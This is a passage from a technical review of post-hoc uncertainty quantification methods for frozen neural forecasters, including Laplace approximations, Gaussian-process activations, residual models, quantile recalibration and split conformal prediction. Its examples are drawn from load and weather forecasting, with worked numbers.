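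With many features, the training data barely vary along some directions, and the weight variance along them stays close to the prior's 1/δ. A new input with a value of 20 in such a direction has a model uncertainty of 20 MW if δ is 1, 63 MW if δ is 0.1, and 200 MW if δ is 0.01. The prior therefore determines how wide the intervals are on the most unfamiliar inputs. Daxberger and colleagues describe two ways to set it. One uses the likelihood on held-out data, but data without any unusual periods provide little information about these directions. The other uses the marginal likelihood, an estimate of how probable the training outcomes are under each prior, and needs no held-out data.

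A 24-hour forecaster has 24 sets of last-layer weights that all use the same features, so the user computes ΦᵀΦ once and then inserts a separate noise variance for each hour. The final layer has to be linear, but the code may define it as another type of layer. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), one of the trained networks that assign sleep stages to recordings ended in a convolution of width one. The researchers rewrote it as a linear layer with the same weights before fitting the approximation.

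### Gaussian-process activations

Bergna and colleagues leave the weights alone and attach uncertainty to the activation functions, the simple nonlinear curves that a network applies to its hidden values. Their method, GAPA, first runs the training inputs through the frozen network and stores the values z that enter the chosen activations. It then treats each activation as a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the original curve. The stored "observations" lie exactly on that curve, so they give no reason to move the mean, and the point forecast stays the same. They do reduce the variance nearby:

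$$v(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf k(z)^{\top}(K+\epsilon I)^{-1}\mathbf k(z),\qquad k(z,z')=c^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

Here k measures how similar two sets of hidden values are, **k**(z) holds the similarities between the new values and the stored ones, K holds the similarities among the stored values, and ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability. With one stored point and ε close to zero, the variance is zero at that point, 63% of c² at a distance of ℓ, and 98% at twice that distance. Beyond that it hardly grows, so a record heatwave and an unusual one could produce almost the same uncertainty in the activation. The last-layer Laplace variance has no such upper limit.

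GAPA compresses the stored points into cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest to each new input, because using every point would be too slow. Using fewer points can only increase the variance, so the shortcut is conservative. GAPA sets the distance ℓ and size c from simple statistics of the training data, without further training.

The variance then has to be propagated through the remaining layers to the forecast. A linear layer multiplies each incoming variance by the square of its weight and adds the results. If two hidden values have standard deviations of 2 and 3 and weights of 3 and −1, the output variance is 9 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 45, a standard deviation of 6.7. A nonlinear layer multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. This takes one pass but treats hidden values as independent. If the two hidden values in the example always moved together, the correct standard deviation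 would be 3.

For regression, Bergna and colleagues added a small network that predicts the noise variance from hidden values, and trained it on observed outcomes. GAPA's prediction intervals therefore require outcomes, although its estimates of model uncertainty do not. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better) on three public datasets of flight delays, song release years and taxi journeys.

| Method | Flight delays | Song years | Taxi journeys |
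|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 18.695 | 5.023 | 3.755 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 18.631 | 4.915 | 3.985 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 19.066 | 5.128 | 4.592 |
| Ensemble | 18.205 | 4.833 | 3.384 |
| GAPA | 18.068 | 4.663 | 4.035 |

GAPA had the best CRPS on two datasets but did worse than the plain network on the third. It had the best likelihood on all three, although a variational form of linearised Laplace came close on flight delays and song years. Some of the improvement may come from the noise network rather than the activations.

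Bergna and colleagues report running times only for image classification. On the handwritten digits, GAPA took 92 seconds to set up and 2.1 seconds to run on the test set. Dropout took 4.3 seconds to run, and the Laplace versions took 2.4 to 17.6. On a 44-layer image network, GAPA took 2.9 seconds, nearly four times as long as the plain network, while last-layer Laplace took 1.0 to 2.0, so a single pass is not always the fastest option. The main limitation they acknowledge is memory, but this should not be a problem for load forecasting, because two years of hourly windows with 256 hidden values each take up about 18 MB per layer.

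### A kernel method for pretrained weather models

Few tests of these methods involve forecasting. Daxberger and colleagues worked mainly with images, and the regression tests of GAPA and those by Edeling and Coveney did not predict future values from sequences of past ones. The sleep study and *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) used time series, but for classification.

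The closest evidence comes from Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*. They added uncertainty to four pretrained weather models, FourCastNetV2, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS, without changing any weights. A neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two inputs' forecasts respond to small changes in the weights. For a linear last layer, this similarity is the product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), and the method coincides with last-layer Laplace. After subtracting the average features, its variance for a new input is

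$$v(x)=\|\varphi(x)\|^2+s^2-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_j\,c_j^2}{\lambda_j+s^2}$$

where λ with subscript j is the sum of the squared feature values of past cases along direction j, c with subscript j is the new input's value along it, and s² is a noise parameter. In the one-feature example, λ is 1,000 and s² is 40, so the formula gives 40 + 0.0385φ². That is exactly a tenth of the Laplace total, 400 + 0.385φ².

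The resemblance is weaker in practice. Miñoza and colleagues built the kernel from 100 start dates in 2021, each three days before a flood, storm or other disaster, rather than from the decades of weather the models were trained on. A large variance therefore means the weather looks unlike those 100 dates. They also estimated the noise from the features instead of the forecast errors, so the variances had no meaningful units until the team rescaled them to reach 90% coverage.

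After rescaling, the 90% intervals for air temperature two metres above the ground covered 89% to 91% of outcomes for all four models, from 6 to 120 hours ahead. The outcomes came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Miñoza and colleagues say the test cases are independent of the calibration data, but they also call all 100 dates calibration samples. Coverage close to 90% may therefore show little more than that the rescaling worked.

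They report narrower intervals than conformal prediction in 81% of valid comparisons, where conformal prediction gave each variable a single width. For AIFS temperatures a day ahead, the figures were 1.98 K for the kernel and 2.86 K for conformal prediction. The kernel's figure is a standard deviation, so the comparison is fair only if the conformal figure is too. If 2.86 K is the half-width of a 90% interval, the kernel's equivalent is larger, at 1.64 × 1.98, or 3.25 K.

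This method should improve on a single interval width by giving harder forecasts wider intervals, but the evidence that it does so is weak. For temperature at a pressure of 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 for AIFS, depending on the horizon, and from 0.07 to 0.27 for Aurora and FourCastNetV2. With 100 dates, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so several of these correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Pangu-Weather's correlation was 0.56 at 6 hours and zero from 12 to 72 hours.

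The number of directions k also matters, because too many can make the uncertainties far too small. With 100 directions for FourCastNetV2, the sum in the formula cancelled 92% of the features' variance, and the researchers had to multiply the remaining uncertainties by 10,000 to reach the target coverage. With ten or fewer directions, it cancelled less than 15%. The researchers recommend keeping the cancelled share below 90%.

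Most of the computation happens once. FourCastNetV2 processed about seven start dates an hour on a modest graphics processor, so 100 dates take about 14 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora needed a larger processor and processed about five an hour. After this one-time step, each forecast needs only one small matrix multiplication, and each model needs about 50 MB of storage.

### Checking the assumptions

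**The approximation assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss.** Early stopping can end training before they reach one. The Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative curvature, so the software still returns a plausible variance. For the last layer, a user with the training outcomes can check by solving the linear regression on the stored features and comparing its weights with the trained ones. If the trained weight in the one-feature example were 5.0 and the regression gave 6.2, the two would be about two posterior standard deviations apart, and the approximation would be centred on the wrong value.

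**Representative inputs.** Suppose only six weeks of the two-year training record survive. The sum of squared features falls from 1,000 to about 58, and the model uncertainty on an ordinary evening rises from 1.2 to 4 MW, although the network learned from all the data. If the six weeks are typical, multiplying their sum by 17 corrects this. If they all come from summer, the uncertainty on winter evenings will be too high, and multiplying the sum won't correct it. A typical sample can be small. Edeling and Coveney found that about 2,000 of 1.25 million training sequences were usually enough to identify the direction of greatest curvature in a network that generates molecules.

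**A known noise variance.** Edeling and Coveney estimated the noise for their concrete data from training residuals instead of held-out ones, which can make the estimate too small. If the load forecaster's training residuals gave a noise estimate of 10 MW instead of 20 MW, the model uncertainty at a feature value of 20 would fall from 12.4 to 6.3 MW. The 90% interval would shrink from ± 39 to ± 19 MW and cover about 59% of outcomes.

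The formula also assumes independent errors. If errors in neighbouring hours had a correlation of 0.8 and the feature changed slowly, the training data would carry about a ninth as much information, and the model uncertainty at 20 would be 33 MW instead of 12.4. Noise that varies with the input is easier to handle. *CLAPS* (2025) gives noisier training cases less weight in the last-layer calculation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling* (Sun and Liang, 2025) instead feeds the frozen network's last hidden values into a second, smaller network that has random noise in its layers and is trained on held-out outcomes. The second network's intervals include the noise from the start.

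Last-layer methods can detect an unfamiliar input only if it changes the features they receive. If a heatwave moves the feature from 2 to 20, the model uncertainty rises tenfold, but if an earlier layer levels off and the feature only reaches 2.1, the uncertainty stays at 1.3 MW. Many recent forecasters, including PatchTST and iTransformer, rescale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, which can remove what made the window unusual. In a language-model test by Bergna and colleagues, last-layer Laplace distinguished unfamiliar from familiar text no better than chance. GAPA did better, but its results depended on the layer. In their image tests, the last of four layers was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the third gave better likelihoods on familiar ones.

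The user can test a load forecaster by adding 10 degrees to the temperatures in a few hundred past summer windows and recomputing the model uncertainty. If the uncertainty hardly changes, the intervals will not widen in a real heatwave, even if their coverage is good on ordinary days.

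## Training a second model to predict the size of the errors

Held-out residuals contain both noise and model error, so a user can leave the forecaster frozen and fit a second, much smaller model to those residuals. This model can be a single number that rescales an existing spread, or a neural network that predicts a different interval width for every series, horizon and input.

### One scale factor

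Suppose each forecast already has a spread u, such as the standard deviation of its dropout passes. Variance scaling multiplies all the spreads by one factor s. For normal errors, the best-fitting factor on n held-out cases with residuals r is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{u_i^2}}$$

The load forecaster's residuals have a standard deviation of 20.9 MW and its dropout spread is 6 MW, so their ratio, s, is about 3.5. Estimating s takes little data because it is a single number. With 500 independent residuals, the relative standard error of s is about 3%.

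Multiplying is a crude way to make up for missing noise, because the factor also magnifies any change in the spread. In the heatwave, where model uncertainty rises to 30 MW, the scaled standard deviation would be 105 MW instead of the correct 36 MW, and the 90% interval would be ± 172 MW instead of ± 59 MW. Setting the variance to au² + b avoids this. With a = 1 and b = 400, the formula gives the right width on ordinary and heatwave evenings. However, the calibration set has to include evenings with different spreads. If u is always close to 6, any a and b with 36a + b = 436 fit equally well, so the user can't tell which values are right.

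### Quantile recalibration

A scale factor makes a distribution wider or narrower but keeps its shape. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a correction that can also change the shape. It uses PIT values, the forecast probabilities F(y) of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred:

1. Compute the PIT value of every case in the calibration set.
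2. For each level p, find R(p), the share of cases whose PIT value is at most p.
3. Smooth R with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases.
4. Replace each new forecast distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecasts' 95% quantiles, the procedure relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. To get a 90% interval, the user finds the original levels that R maps to 5% and 95% and takes the forecast's quantiles at those levels as the endpoints.

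Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight small regression datasets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it slightly increased the error on two of the eight. Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration only with enough independent data from an unchanging distribution, and an hourly load record doesn't meet those conditions. The need for such data may explain why a similar correction for 14 foundation models worked much less well when researchers fitted it on the earliest forecasts instead of a random sample.

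The starting distribution also has to be wide enough. A hundred dropout passes of the load forecaster span roughly ± 15 MW, so nearly half of all outcomes fall outside that range and have a PIT value of exactly 0 or 1. Relabelling can't recover how far outside they were. A spread this narrow needs added noise or a scale factor before relabelling.

In *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup*, Vavrek, MacDonald and Lai (2026) compared the two corrections on a network that estimates how much of the energy in a radiation detector came from a signal source. They ran 200 dropout passes per case, fitted the corrections on half of the validation data and tested them on the other half. The average gap between stated and measured coverage was 0.33 for the raw spread. A scale factor of 5.7 cut it to 0.15, and isotonic recalibration cut it to 0.05.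 But the recalibrated coverage stayed close to its target only up to a stated level of about 50%, and most users want 80% or 90%.

### Spreads that rank cases wrongly

Scaling and recalibration apply the same rule to every case, so neither can fix a spread that is small on hard cases and large on easy ones. Suppose half of evenings are easy and half are hard, and the load forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW on the easy ones and 30 MW on the hard ones, but the dropout spread is 8 MW on easy evenings and 4 MW on hard ones. A scale factor chosen for 90% coverage overall would give ± 77 MW on easy evenings, which covers every outcome, and ± 38 MW on hard ones, which covers 80%. The correct 90% intervals are ± 16 MW on easy evenings and ± 49 MW on hard ones.

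A constant interval of ±38 MW would have almost the same coverage on both kinds of evening and be half as wide on the easy evenings. A predicted spread that ranks cases badly is therefore worse than a constant interval. The user can check the ranking by sorting held-out cases into about five groups by predicted spread and seeing whether the typical residual grows from one group to the next. It did in the detector example, so the scale factor multiplied a useful spread.

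### Predicting the variance from inputs and forecasts

If the existing spread fails this check, or if there isn't one, the user can train a model g to predict the variance of the residuals directly. The usual loss comes from the normal distribution:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2}{g_i}+\log g_i\right]$$

f is the frozen forecaster and gᵢ is the predicted variance for case i. When a group of cases must share one value of g, the loss is lowest if that value is their mean squared residual. For the load forecaster on ordinary evenings this is 436, the total variance, so the user doesn't need to add a noise term. The network usually outputs the logarithm of g, which keeps the variance positive.

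Bramlage and Curio feed both the input x and the forecast f(x) into g, in a method they call IO-CUE. It needs no access to the forecaster's weights or hidden values. They argue that fitting the variance after the forecaster is also more stable than training the two together, because in joint training a poor estimate of either one distorts the other.

The forecaster's input helps the second model most in predicting the noise. Two evenings can have the same forecast of 500 MW but very different noise, and a model that receives only the forecast must give both the same width. Bramlage and Curio include the forecast because an unusual output can be a sign that the input is unlike the forecaster's training data. This is more plausible when the output is an image with thousands of pixels, or perhaps a 24-hour load profile, than when it is a single number.

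IO-CUE had a better likelihood than BayesCap, an earlier method that uses only the forecasts, on six of nine standard regression datasets. It tied on one and was worse on two. On the yacht dataset it did much worse, with a calibration error of 0.24 against 0.02 for BayesCap. In a harder test, estimating the distance to each point in a photograph, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.53 for IO-CUE, 0.40 for a five-member ensemble and 0.35 for BayesCap. Bramlage and Curio fitted the variance models in this test on a tenth of the images used to train the forecaster, a shortcut that users of a load forecaster should avoid.

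A residual model has little basis for predicting errors unlike any in its data. When Bramlage and Curio flipped the photographs, the chance that a flipped image received a higher uncertainty than a normal one was 79% for IO-CUE and 97% for the ensemble. Adding artificially altered images to the fitting data improved detection considerably. This works for photographs because blurring one doesn't change the true distances. In load forecasting, however, adding 10 degrees to a past temperature would change the load by an unknown amount.

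### Predicting quantiles from the forecaster's features

Huang and Qiu use the frozen network's last hidden values, or features, to predict a quantile of the error. They call their method FFDCI, although some of the paper's tables label it DDFCI. It works as follows:

1. Run the validation data through the forecaster and store the features, along with the absolute residual for every series and horizon.
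2. Train a small network with two hidden layers to predict the 90% quantile of the absolute residual from the features, using pinball loss.
3. In operation, issue the interval ŷ ± (q̂ + a), where ŷ is the forecast, q̂ is the predicted quantile and a is a correction that starts at zero.
4. Update a separately for each series and horizon as outcomes arrive.

If C with subscript t is the interval for outcome y at time t, the update is

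$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma\big(1-\mathbf 1\{y_t\in C_t\}-\alpha\big)$$

Huang and Qiu set α to 0.1 and the step size γ to 0.002. A miss then widens the interval by 0.0018 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.0002, so the width settles where one outcome in ten is a miss. This equation is the one to implement, because the paper's step-by-step listing reverses the sign and would widen the interval after a hit.

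The correction is slow. Suppose one unit of the data is 100 MW and coverage has fallen to 80%. The correction then grows by an average of 0.02 MW an hour, so adding 5 MW to each side of the interval takes more than ten days. It also starts late at long horizons, because the outcome of a 96-step forecast is known only 96 steps later.

The tests used the same three forecasters and 12 datasets as Huang and Qiu's dropout experiment. Averaged over the forecasters, FFDCI's intervals contained between 87.3% and 89.8% of the true values, depending on the dataset, against a target of 90%. They were 0.6% to 20.3% shorter than those of the best competing method in the main comparison. Coverage was lowest on one of the electrical-transformer datasets. A larger step size raised it above 88%, the minimum that Huang and Qiu count as valid, but also increased the average interval length to 1.344. A competing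 method covered 89.6% with an average length of 1.273.

Huang and Qiu then removed each part of the method in turn. The table gives the average over the three forecasters for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Coverage, full method | Coverage without correction | Coverage without features | Extra length without features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 89.3% | 79.5% | 90.5% | 7.0% |
| Electricity | 89.3% | 86.9% | 89.6% | 4.5% |
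| Solar power | 89.8% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Transformers (ETTh1) | 89.2% | 87.7% | 93.1% | 32.7% |

Across all 12 datasets, removing the correction lowered overall coverage by between 1.1 and 9.8 percentage points. The drop can be much larger for a single series. For electricity, coverage of the worst series fell from 85.2% to 39.8%, although overall coverage fell by only 2.4 points.

Replacing the feature-based quantiles with a fixed starting width lengthened the intervals by 4.1% to 41.8%. Some of that extra length came with higher coverage. If errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 89.2% to 93.1% requires intervals about 13% wider. At equal coverage, the intervals without features would therefore be roughly 17% longer on the ETTh1 transformer data and about 3% longer on the weather data. The solar result requires no such adjustment. Solar panels produce nothing at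 night, which probably explains why a width that depends on the features helps so much on that data.

### Why learned quantiles cover too little

Without the correction, FFDCI's quantiles covered about 84% of outcomes on average, similar to the coverage of the networks Huang and Qiu retrained with quantile outputs. Changes in the data over time probably explain part of the shortfall, but leakage may also have contributed, because they had already used the validation set for early stopping of the forecasters and they split it at random to train the quantile network.

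Learned quantiles would tend to fall short even without these problems. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied a linear model with the correct form, independent data and normally distributed inputs. For an upper quantile at level α, with d inputs and n training cases, they proved that coverage is approximately

$$\alpha-\Big(\alpha-\frac12\Big)\frac dn$$

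when d/n is small. With ten cases per input, a 90% quantile covers about 86% of outcomes.

The main cause is estimation error in the weights, which puts the learned quantile too low for some inputs and too high for others. These errors lower average coverage because outcomes become rarer further from the forecast. The load forecaster's correct 95% quantile is 34 MW above the forecast. If the learned quantile is 10 MW too low on half of evenings and 10 MW too high on the rest, it covers 88% and 98% of outcomes, an average of 93%. An interval with the same error in both limits covers 86% on average instead of 90%.

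Larger networks can fall further short of the intended coverage. Bai and colleagues trained networks to predict the 90% quantile on six real datasets, none of them a forecasting task. Coverage ranged from 76% to 89% with 64 units per layer, and from 63% to 88% with 512. When they trained only the last layer of the larger network, coverage rose to between 88% and 90%. This is a reason to fit a linear quantile model to a forecaster's frozen features before trying a deeper one. Correlation between hours makes the shortage of data worse. At the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, 1,000 hours are equivalent to about 111 independent ones, fewer than the 256 features per series in Huang and Qiu's forecasters.

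The remedy is to correct the learned quantiles on outcomes that the residual model wasn't fitted to, either once before deployment or continuously, as FFDCI does. A one-off correction requires splitting the held-out data into three parts: one to fit the residual model, one to correct its quantiles and one to test the result.

### Altered inputs and post-processing in weather forecasting

Another method also needs only the model's forecasts. It changes the inputs slightly, reruns the frozen model and measures how far the forecast moves. If the load forecast rises by 5 MW per degree and the temperature input has an error of about 1 degree, the rerun forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 5 MW. This is a sensible way to account for uncertain inputs, but it leaves out the noise in the load and the model's errors.

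Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared this approach with statistical post-processing, the weather services' term for correcting forecasts with a model of past errors. They used Pangu-Weather, which returns point forecasts, and altered its starting conditions in three ways, with 50 runs each:

- **Random noise** added independently to every variable and location.
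- **Starting states from ECMWF**, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts.
- **Past differences**, meaning the scaled difference between two past weather states from the same month in different years.

They also fitted two post-processing models to forecasts from 2018 to 2021. EasyUQ estimates the whole distribution of outcomes from the point forecast alone, separately for each location and horizon. It assumes only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. The other model is a neural network that also receives the location and other forecast variables and returns a mean and a standard deviation.

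The table gives the average CRPS for temperature two metres above the ground in Europe in 2022, where lower is better.

| Method | 6–48 hours | 48–120 hours | Over 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Random noise | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| ECMWF starting states | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| Past differences | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| EasyUQ | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

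Post-processing gave the best temperature forecasts up to five days ahead and the best calibration overall. All three sets of altered inputs gave distributions that were too narrow for temperature and wind near the ground. The ECMWF starting states did especially badly, probably because they differ systematically from the reanalysis data used to train Pangu-Weather. The amount of random noise also needs tuning for each model. Bülte and colleagues used a noise level of 0.001, whereas the developers of FourCastNet used 0.3.

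EasyUQ is encouraging for a load forecaster because it performed nearly as well as the neural network with no settings to tune, but it had four years of past forecasts to learn from. Running the forecasting model on altered inputs can work with much less history. It also produces weather maps that are consistent from place to place, while post-processing treats each location separately. However, this method requires 50 model runs per forecast.

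The comparison with ECMWF is less conclusive, because Bülte and colleagues didn't post-process the physics-based ensemble. They cite a Norwegian study in which Pangu-Weather and physics-based forecasts were about equally good once both had been post-processed. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) makes the same objection to many such comparisons and proposes converting single-valued forecasts from both types of model into distributions before computing the CRPS.

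Weather services can post-process forecasts from AI models with little extra work. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025), Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran its existing post-processing system on point forecasts from AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, without changing any settings. Accuracy improved about as much as it did for physics-based forecasts, and blending the two types improved it further. Such studies are still few, according to *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026). It cites Kocsis and Baran (2026), who post-processed wind forecasts from a probabilistic version of AIFS. Ensemble model output statistics, which fits a distribution of a fixed shape, did better than quantile regression, especially at short horizons.

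## Split conformal prediction around a fixed forecaster

Intervals built from a second model's quantiles tend to contain too few of the true values until the user corrects them on fresh outcomes. Split conformal prediction makes this correction and has a proof of coverage. It also works for a forecaster with no spread estimate, and it needs nothing from the model except its forecasts.

### The procedure

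The method starts from a score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. The usual choice is the absolute residual. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Run the frozen forecaster on every case in the calibration set and compute the scores.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
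3. Add that score to each new forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the two limits.

With 99 scores and a 90% target, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 35 MW, a forecast of 500 MW gets an interval from 465 to 535 MW. A forecaster with a 24-hour horizon needs a separate calculation for each hour ahead, because its errors usually grow with the horizon. The method requires running the forecaster once per calibration case and sorting the scores.

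The "+ 1" in the rank matters most when there are few scores. With eight scores, the rank for 90% coverage is nine, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval needs at least nine scores for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited 13 software packages, mostly on simulated data for which the coverage guarantee must hold. The basic split conformal routines of four major libraries met their target in every test. But two forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, use only two past errors by default, and their nominal 90% intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes. With 20 errors they still covered only 86%, because the libraries take an ordinary 90th percentile instead of the corrected rank. Manokhin was presenting a rival package, but simple arithmetic also predicts low coverage with two past errors, since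 a new error falls below the larger of them only two-thirds of the time.

### Why the interval covers the outcome

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are the simplest example. If the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

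The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when its score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, so

$$P(\text{covered})=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1},\qquad 1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{covered})\;<\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 scores this is exactly 90%, and with 1,000 it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound always holds, but the upper bound requires distinct scores. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) proves both bounds for a score described below.

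The argument doesn't require an accurate forecaster or normally distributed errors. A model that forecast 500 MW for every hour of the year would also get valid intervals, but they would be much wider. The argument does require the developer to fix the forecaster and the score before using the calibration outcomes. Early stopping on the calibration set would break this condition.

### What the 90% averages over

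The probability in the proof is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set gives a fixed width, whose true coverage may be above or below 90%. For 99 independent scores from a continuous distribution, that coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, because replacing each score with the probability of a smaller one gives 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of these.

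Coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of sets would give coverage below 85%. A user who wants more certainty can use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. The 95th smallest of the 99 scores gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets, but it typically widens the load forecaster's interval from ±34 to ±41 MW.

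With 1,000 independent scores, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point. But 1,000 hourly scores with the strong autocorrelation used earlier are equivalent to only about 111 independent ones, which raises the standard deviation to nearly 3 points.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it averages over easy and hard cases. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual input, such as one exact combination of temperature and recent load. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Barber and colleagues that this is impossible in general without assumptions about the distribution, even with independent data.

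A method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every combination of inputs, whatever the data distribution, would need uselessly wide intervals everywhere. Two electricity grids could have loads that behave identically except at one narrow combination of temperature and recent load, which occurs once in a million hours. At that combination, the load is about 500 MW on the first grid and 5,000 MW on the second. A calibration set of 1,000 hours has only a 0.1% chance of including such an hour, so the two grids nearly always produce indistinguishable data and therefore the same intervals. To cover 90% of outcomes at that combination on both grids, most of those intervals would have to contain both 500 and 5,000 MW. The same reasoning applies to any other load value and any other rare combination.

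The user can achieve coverage within each of a few large groups by splitting the calibration scores by group and taking a separate quantile for each. If a sixth of 1,000 calibration hours are volatile, the volatile group has about 167 scores, and its 90% width is the 152nd smallest. Oliveira and colleagues extend this guarantee to dependent data, with an error term that grows as the smallest group becomes rarer. The grouping rule must use only information available at forecast time, and the user should choose it without looking at the calibration scores.

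### Choosing the score

The rank argument works for any score, so the choice of score affects the shape and width of the intervals but not their marginal coverage.

**Signed residuals** suit forecasts that are biased or have lopsided errors. With 99 calibration cases, the user adds the 5th smallest and the 95th smallest signed residuals to the forecast, which limits misses to 5% on each side. If the load forecaster were biased 10 MW low, absolute residuals would give an interval of about ±38 MW. Signed residuals would give an interval from 24 MW below the forecast to 44 MW above it, which is about 10% narrower. Limiting misses to 5% on each side requires at least 19 calibration scores.

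**Scaled residuals** make the interval width vary from case to case. The user divides each absolute residual by a spread u, which can come from dropout, an ensemble, a Laplace approximation or a second model of the errors. If q is the conformal quantile of these ratios, the interval for a new case is ŷ ± qu. In the earlier example of easy and hard evenings, dividing by accurate spreads of 10 and 30 MW gives 90% coverage on both and an average half-width of 33 MW, compared with 38 MW for absolute residuals. Dividing by the misleading dropout spreads of 8 and 4 MW raises the average to 58 MW without helping on hard evenings, but overall coverage is still 90%.

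Dropout spreads usually leave out the noise, so dividing the residuals by them makes the intervals far too wide in a heatwave, as a single scale factor also does. Adding the noise variance to the dropout variance before dividing avoids this. In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used a conformal calibration set to rescale the dropout intervals of a network that reconstructs conditions inside a heat exchanger, to reach 95% nominal coverage.

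The software must compute the spread the same way for calibration cases and new ones. Manokhin found that two libraries could break this rule when they estimated the spread from the errors of similar past cases, or neighbours. The libraries counted each calibration case as one of its own neighbours, which made its score too small. With five neighbours, the nominal 90% intervals covered 83.6% of outcomes.

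**Conformalised quantile regression**, which Romano and colleagues introduced, starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. The score is the distance by which the outcome misses the band between them:

$$E=\max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-y,\;\; y-\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)\}$$

If the predicted quantiles are 470 and 525 MW, an outcome of 535 MW scores 10. An outcome of 500 MW scores −25, because it lies 25 MW inside the nearer limit. The user then moves both limits outwards by the conformal quantile of these scores. If that quantile is 4 MW, the interval becomes 466 to 529 MW. If the quantile is negative, the original interval was too wide and it shrinks.

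In simulated data with uneven noise and outliers, Romano and colleagues obtained an average interval length of 2.91 with absolute residuals, 2.86 with scaled residuals and 1.99 with conformalised quantiles. Coverage was between 91% and 92% with all three. Conformalised quantiles also tended to give shorter intervals than the alternatives on 11 real regression datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gave shorter intervals than a similar one by Kivaranovic and colleagues.

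Romano and colleagues used neural networks that output the two quantiles directly. A fixed forecaster can't do this, but a small quantile model fitted to its residuals can supply the quantiles. Huang and Qiu learned quantiles from frozen features, and without correction these covered about 84% of outcomes. A conformal correction would bring this to 90% if the calibration and test periods were exchangeable.

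### Dropout, ensembles and quantiles on real series

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of spread estimate and conformal score on time series. The spread estimates came from Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, two kinds of ensemble with 15 networks each, and networks retrained to return 99 quantiles. The scores included absolute residuals, scaled residuals, the distance outside a predicted band, and a measure of how far the outcome lies from the nearest sampled forecasts. Three types of network forecast one step ahead on six real datasets, including solar power, wind power and pedestrian counts. The target coverage was 90%, and the calibration set moved forward after each outcome.

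Nonconformity scores that used the spread generally gave better intervals than absolute residuals, but the results depended on the source of uncertainty. Schweizer and colleagues measured interval quality with a version of the Winkler score that penalises low coverage more heavily, where lower values are better. On a synthetic wave with uneven noise, the quantile networks had values of about 0.60 when the nonconformity score used their spread, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for absolute residuals. The dropout spread also varied, but it followed the network's sensitivity to its inputs rather than the noise.

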